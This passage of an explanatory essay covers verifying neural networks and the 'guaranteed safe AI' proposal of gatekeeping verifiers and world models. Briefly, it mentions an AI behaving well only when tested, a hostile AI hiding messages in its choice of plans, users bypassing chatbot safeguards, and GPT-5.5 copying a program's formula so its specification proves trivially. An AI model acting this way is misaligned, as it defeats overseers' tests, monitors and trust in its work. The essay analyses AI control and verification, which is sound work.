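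In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured how much such proofs leave out on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that regions around the training images covered none of the test images. A new digit can be further from the nearest training image than an altered image that the network gets wrong. The region where a verifier can prove the network correct must exclude the altered image, so it doesn't reach the new digit.

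### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues proposed that engineers instead specify the behaviour of the entire car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. Engineers can write that requirement without describing the network or what pedestrians look like, and then work out from it what the network has to get right.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tests a simulated car with automatic emergency braking against the requirement that it never hit a stationary car in front of it. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies the camera's images.

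They ran the simulation first with an imaginary classifier that was always right, and then with one that was always wrong. At some speeds and distances, the car avoided a crash with the first classifier but not with the second. A classification error can cause a crash only in those cases, so the researchers concentrated on them. They tested AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on generated pictures of a car on a desert road, and it tended to miss cars in the middle of dark pictures. This mistake led to a crash at 25 mph and 40 metres, but a mistake at 28 mph and 50 metres was harmless. Another classifier missed a car less than five metres away, but this made no difference because the radar covers such short distances.

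Engineers learn more from this than from local robustness, because it separates dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. But they still have to define an obstacle. The researchers knew which pictures contained a car because they had put it there, and nobody supplies that information on a real road. A proof about the whole car would need a model of how pedestrians appear to a camera in every posture and kind of weather, and building one seems about as hard as the original problem. Dreossi and colleagues looked for failures and did not expect to prove the system correct. Their pictures varied only in brightness and in the position of the other car.

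The requirement for the whole car also needs validation. Dreossi and colleagues introduced their example with a minimum distance of five metres and then tested only whether the distance stayed above zero. A car that stops an inch from a pedestrian passes that test but violates the five-metre minimum. A car that never moves off meets both requirements. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag might also meet both, unless its braking causes another car to hit it from behind.

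### Learning a specification from examples

Seshia and colleagues suggested that an approximate specification of the network itself might be enough, and that software could infer it from examples of behaviour. Geng and colleagues did something like this for handwritten digits. For each digit, they recorded which ReLUs were active and which were inactive for nearly all its training images. They used a verifier to prove that the network labels every input producing this pattern as that digit. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images.

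The researchers had to choose how strict to make the patterns. A pattern made only of ReLUs that behaved the same way for every training image of a zero matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but also 20 images of other digits. Adding ReLUs that behaved the same way for at least 99% of the training zeros made the pattern stricter, and it then matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit.

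*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) proposes that a pattern covering all the data in a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. Engineers lack such a definition for pedestrians. But the pattern comes from the trained network, so it describes the inputs the network assigns to the class. One of the proved patterns for the digit 1 matched a test image labelled 7. Geng and colleagues gave this as an example of imperfect data. The image may have been a badly written 7, but a person had to look at it to decide.

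The emergency-braking system would have a worse problem. If its network misses pedestrians in the dark, images of them probably won't produce the usual pedestrian pattern, so the proof wouldn't cover the people the car is likely to hit.

### Checking assumptions on the road

Seshia and colleagues also wanted engineers to identify assumptions about the environment that would guarantee the requirement, and to have the car monitor them as it drives. With emergency braking, one assumption might be that the camera image is bright enough, which is easy to measure. Another would be that the classifier detects every pedestrian, which the car cannot check without a second sensor. The radar can help only within 30 metres, which was too late in the simulated crash from 40 metres.

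A car also needs a safe response when an assumption fails. Seshia and colleagues pointed to designs in which a simpler, verified backup takes over. They thought autonomous driving would need checks of this kind because proving everything in advance would be difficult, if not impossible. By 2017, they had extracted suitable assumptions only in simple cases.

Monitoring the environment model's assumptions seems the most useful of these proposals for validation, because it can reveal that the model is wrong while there is still time to act. But it works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down, so the designers of the Thule warning station could have monitored every assumption in their model and still mistaken the moon for missiles.

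### More expressive specifications

The first version of VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, could express constraints on the inputs and outputs of only one network. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that accepts requirements about several networks and translates them for nine existing verifiers. An engineer can require, for example, that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 on every allowed input. This would be a good way to compare a retrained network with the one it replaces, provided the old one was right.

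The new version of the language from Roy and colleagues also allows a query to use the same network several times and to constrain its hidden layers. These constraints could express the activation patterns that Geng and colleagues used. Repeated uses of the network could represent successive seconds of an aircraft encounter, although somebody would still have to describe how the aircraft move between those seconds.

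*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for proving global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs. Engineers therefore don't have to choose particular photographs around which to prove robustness. But a network that never reports a pedestrian also meets this requirement, so a proof of global robustness doesn't show that a network can detect pedestrians.

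## Could proofs guarantee that advanced AI is safe?

Engineers who specify a braking system have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, and for an AI system that makes plans, writes software and advises people, they would have to decide what counts as harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposed a way to give such systems mathematical guarantees. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, lead author of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*.

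Proponents of safety proofs argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in advanced AI. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### How the proposal works

The proposal uses the same three inputs as any verification problem, but its environment model, called a world model, may have to include people, economies or ecosystems. The safety specification states which effects on that world are acceptable. The verifier stands between the AI and the world. For example, the AI might plan the output of a country's power stations.

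1. The AI proposes a plan for tomorrow.
2. The world model gives the plan's possible consequences, such as the current in each power line, for the weather and demand it allows.
3. The verifier tries to prove that these consequences meet the specification, for instance that the chance of a blackout is below one in a million.
4. If it succeeds, the plan takes effect. If not, the AI has to propose another, or a trusted backup system runs the grid.

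Checking one plan at a time doesn't require analyzing the neural network that wrote it. This avoids a limit of Reluplex and its successors, which prove properties of a network's weights and work only for networks far smaller than frontier language models. Checking a plan also addresses what an output causes, whereas a proof about weights alone covers only which output follows from which input.

A hostile AI could still hide a message in its choice among several acceptable plans. Supporters have suggested requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI must either give that answer or refuse. But most planning problems have many acceptable answers, and for those the verifier could at best limit the AI's choice.

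Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited. 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
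| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI. 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive ones | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests. 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever. 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

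They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The levels assume that each approach succeeds, so a high level doesn't show that a particular model is accurate. Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones used an exhaustive search and a hand-written model, so it would rank high on both scales, even though the model assumes that the intruder never turns.

The paper itself describes many of the difficulties. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a world model detailed enough to trace what people do with the advice, and a definition of harm that settles disputed cases. They could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to determine what it believes. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary situations and fail once a capable system optimises for it. Software could try to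 learn people's values from their behaviour, but most kinds of data fit several possible sets of values, however much data is collected.

Learned world models have a related weakness. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that these models are built to predict and usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety argument needs. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without showing how safety changes as visibility gets worse.

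### A bound on the benefit of a proof

A simple calculation, which is not part of the proposal, illustrates how much a proof can contribute. It uses one approved plan and three numbers.

- δ (delta): the proof shows that, under the world model, the plan violates the specification with probability at most δ.
- ε (epsilon): the model's distribution over outcomes differs from the real one by at most ε in total variation. This means that no event's real probability differs from its modelled probability by more than ε.
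- γ (gamma): the real probability of harm that the specification does not forbid.

The real probability of violating the specification is then at most δ + ε. Any harm either violates the specification or does not, so

real probability of harm ≤ δ + ε + γ.

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻², the bound is 1.0001% plus γ. A proof that made δ a million times smaller would lower the bound to just over 1% plus γ, whereas halving ε, the model's error, would lower it to about 0.5% plus γ. The verifier can establish only δ. People have to validate ε and γ, and they may not know what to measure for γ.

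The real risk could be far below the bound. A model meant to predict every detail of the world would have an ε close to 1, so in practice ε should cover only events that matter to the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a series of steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification under the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, this lower bound is 99% for one step but only 37% for a hundred. This supports their suggestion to approve a system for a limited time, monitor it while it runs, and then verify it again.

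### A cautious world model

The proposal deals with ε mainly by using a cautious model, which gives a range of possibilities instead of a single forecast. The model could include everything people might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to prove the plan safe in every case. If the real world is among those cases, ε drops out and the bound becomes δ + γ.

A delivery robot's model might allow pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A proof that the robot never hits anyone would then cover every path a walker could take, without anyone having to predict which one. It would not cover a person running for a bus at 6 metres per second. Raising the limit to 13, faster than any sprinter, would include the runner, but the robot could then hardly move on a crowded pavement.

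Engineers therefore have to show that the range covers everything relevant and is narrow enough for the system to be useful, instead of showing that a forecast is accurate. This is often easier, because a limit on how fast people run is easier to defend than a prediction of where someone will walk.

Proving safety is much harder when the AI's output is a message. Critics have asked what a cautious model of human psychology would look like. If the model allows any reaction to a message, nobody can prove any message safe. If it excludes some reactions, somebody has to justify excluding them, and the AI may be better than that person at finding exceptions. A cautious model also does not address γ.

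### Whether the models can be built

Critics of the proposal argue that physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of rules that a computer could use to work out what a new molecule does to a human body. They add that even with such rules, nobody could measure the body's initial state well enough. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

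Dalrymple and colleagues think current physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, so a world model could in principle rest on them. These theories could supply the missing rules but not the missing measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense amount of computation required as a main obstacle.

A more convincing reply is that a safety proof rarely needs an exact prediction. Supporters suggest that one could prove a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But a DNA sequence can encode a toxin and harm people without infecting anyone, so this specification would leave a large γ.

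Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, thinks even this kind of biology is out of reach. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had earlier proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify that their products are safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The 2024 paper includes a narrower proposal for a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That looks feasible if somebody supplies a list of those pathogens, but the proof would not cover any that the list omits.

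Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the threats directly and argue about each one. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. A list of threats also makes assumptions explicit. The advantage of a formal model is that a machine can work out consequences of the assumptions that people would miss.

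The paper also argues, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict only the effects its own plan depends on, while a safety proof has to account for every effect the specification covers. The AI's model may also be unreadable to the people who would have to audit it.

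### What the guarantees could cover

Supporters have conceded that chatbots are not a promising application, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. They instead propose verifying systems such as power grids, supply chains and industrial control. Critics complain that supporters cite closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general systems to argue that they are necessary. The complaint seems fair. The best answer is that verified infrastructure would be harder for a dangerous AI to attack, which is a good reason to verify infrastructure but does not make the AI itself safe.

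Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit, verified software to compete poorly with machine learning at what machine learning does best. This objection applies to replacing neural networks with such software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark hopes to do this by extracting the algorithms that networks have learned. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. Unlike addition, most tasks that people give to neural networks have no agreed definition.

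A verifier that checks outputs leaves the network in place, so it avoids that objection. Developers would still have to spend time and money on it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall once developers can reuse specifications and verification methods.

Tegmark would also make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies cannot sell drugs without figures for side effects. This comparison supports requiring numbers but gives little reason to require proofs, because drug companies get their figures from trials. Dalrymple and colleagues think trials alone are not enough for advanced AI, since a system may face new conditions or behave differently when it detects a test. A regulator who accepted their alternative would still need evidence about ε and γ, much of it from observation.

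### When machines write the proofs

Tegmark predicts that AI will transform formal verification. He stresses that people don't need to trust the AI that finds a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People need to validate only the definitions and a short statement, rather than the proof's 17 million lines. The statement is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has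 real part ½, apart from the zeros at negative even integers. The conjecture dates from 1859, so mathematicians had agreed on what it says long before the proof. There is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

Making proofs easier to produce reduces δ, but it does not reduce ε or γ unless AI also helps people write better models and specifications. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, made a similar point in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme. She argued that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, so people need to examine those carefully.

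AI systems can write specifications too, but they often miss the stated intention. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The researchers gave each model the program and the contest problem, without mentioning that the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The researchers' automated method classed GPT-5.5's specifications as faithful for 26% of the programs, and those of two other models for 25% and 24%.

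These figures probably understate what the models can do. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, and their method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. If all 303 were faithful, GPT-5.5's rate would be 60%.

In 33 cases, the faulty program passed verification against GPT-5.5's specification. Wang and colleagues classed six of these specifications as too weak to expose the bug and 27 as misled, meaning they followed the program's mistake instead of the requirement.

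Copying the program into its specification can make a proof easier. One contest problem defined a shape's size step by step, each size building on the last, and a correct program computed it directly as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given the problem and the program, it wrote a step-by-step specification that the verifier could not prove. When it was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately, as it would have even if the formula had been wrong.

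Shorter tasks and specialised tools give better results. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that a tool called Monty achieved success rates of 76% and 90% on the main test set, depending on the language model it used. Monty formalises individual assertions, which are much simpler than a safety specification for a power grid.

AI can also help catch bad specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The tool uses one language model to translate a specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another to compare the translation with that requirement. On programs in the language Dafny, it rejected 94.5% of the mismatched specifications, all of which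 had passed verification, and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. But it checks specifications only against the English requirement, so it cannot find a danger that the requirement left out.

To check that a specification is right, somebody has to ask people what they want. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. But people are not very good at judging a specification by reading it. Expert reviewers gave a strong rating to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, even though returning an empty list would always satisfy it.

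Concrete examples are easier to judge than specifications. The tool TiCoder shows developers test cases on which several AI-written programs give different results, and developers choose the results they want. In a study of 15 developers, using the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate safety specifications differ. This seems a good way to uncover disagreements, but a question about the side effects of a new gene sequence will take longer to answer than one about what a program should do with a list.

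### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed the idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the proposal. The original plan was to build tools for modelling and proof, train AI to use them, and demonstrate guarantees in physical applications. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for releasing powerful AI only behind the kind of "gatekeepers" the proposal describes.

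ARIA cancelled the AI-training part in late 2025 and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it did so because the programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. Dalrymple remains its technical adviser.

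Software is a sensible place to start because people designed most of the environment a proof has to describe. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

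According to ARIA, the physical applications have produced models but no guaranteed system in use. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA is still developing its general toolkit, which it intends to release as open-source software. The programme ends in 2027.
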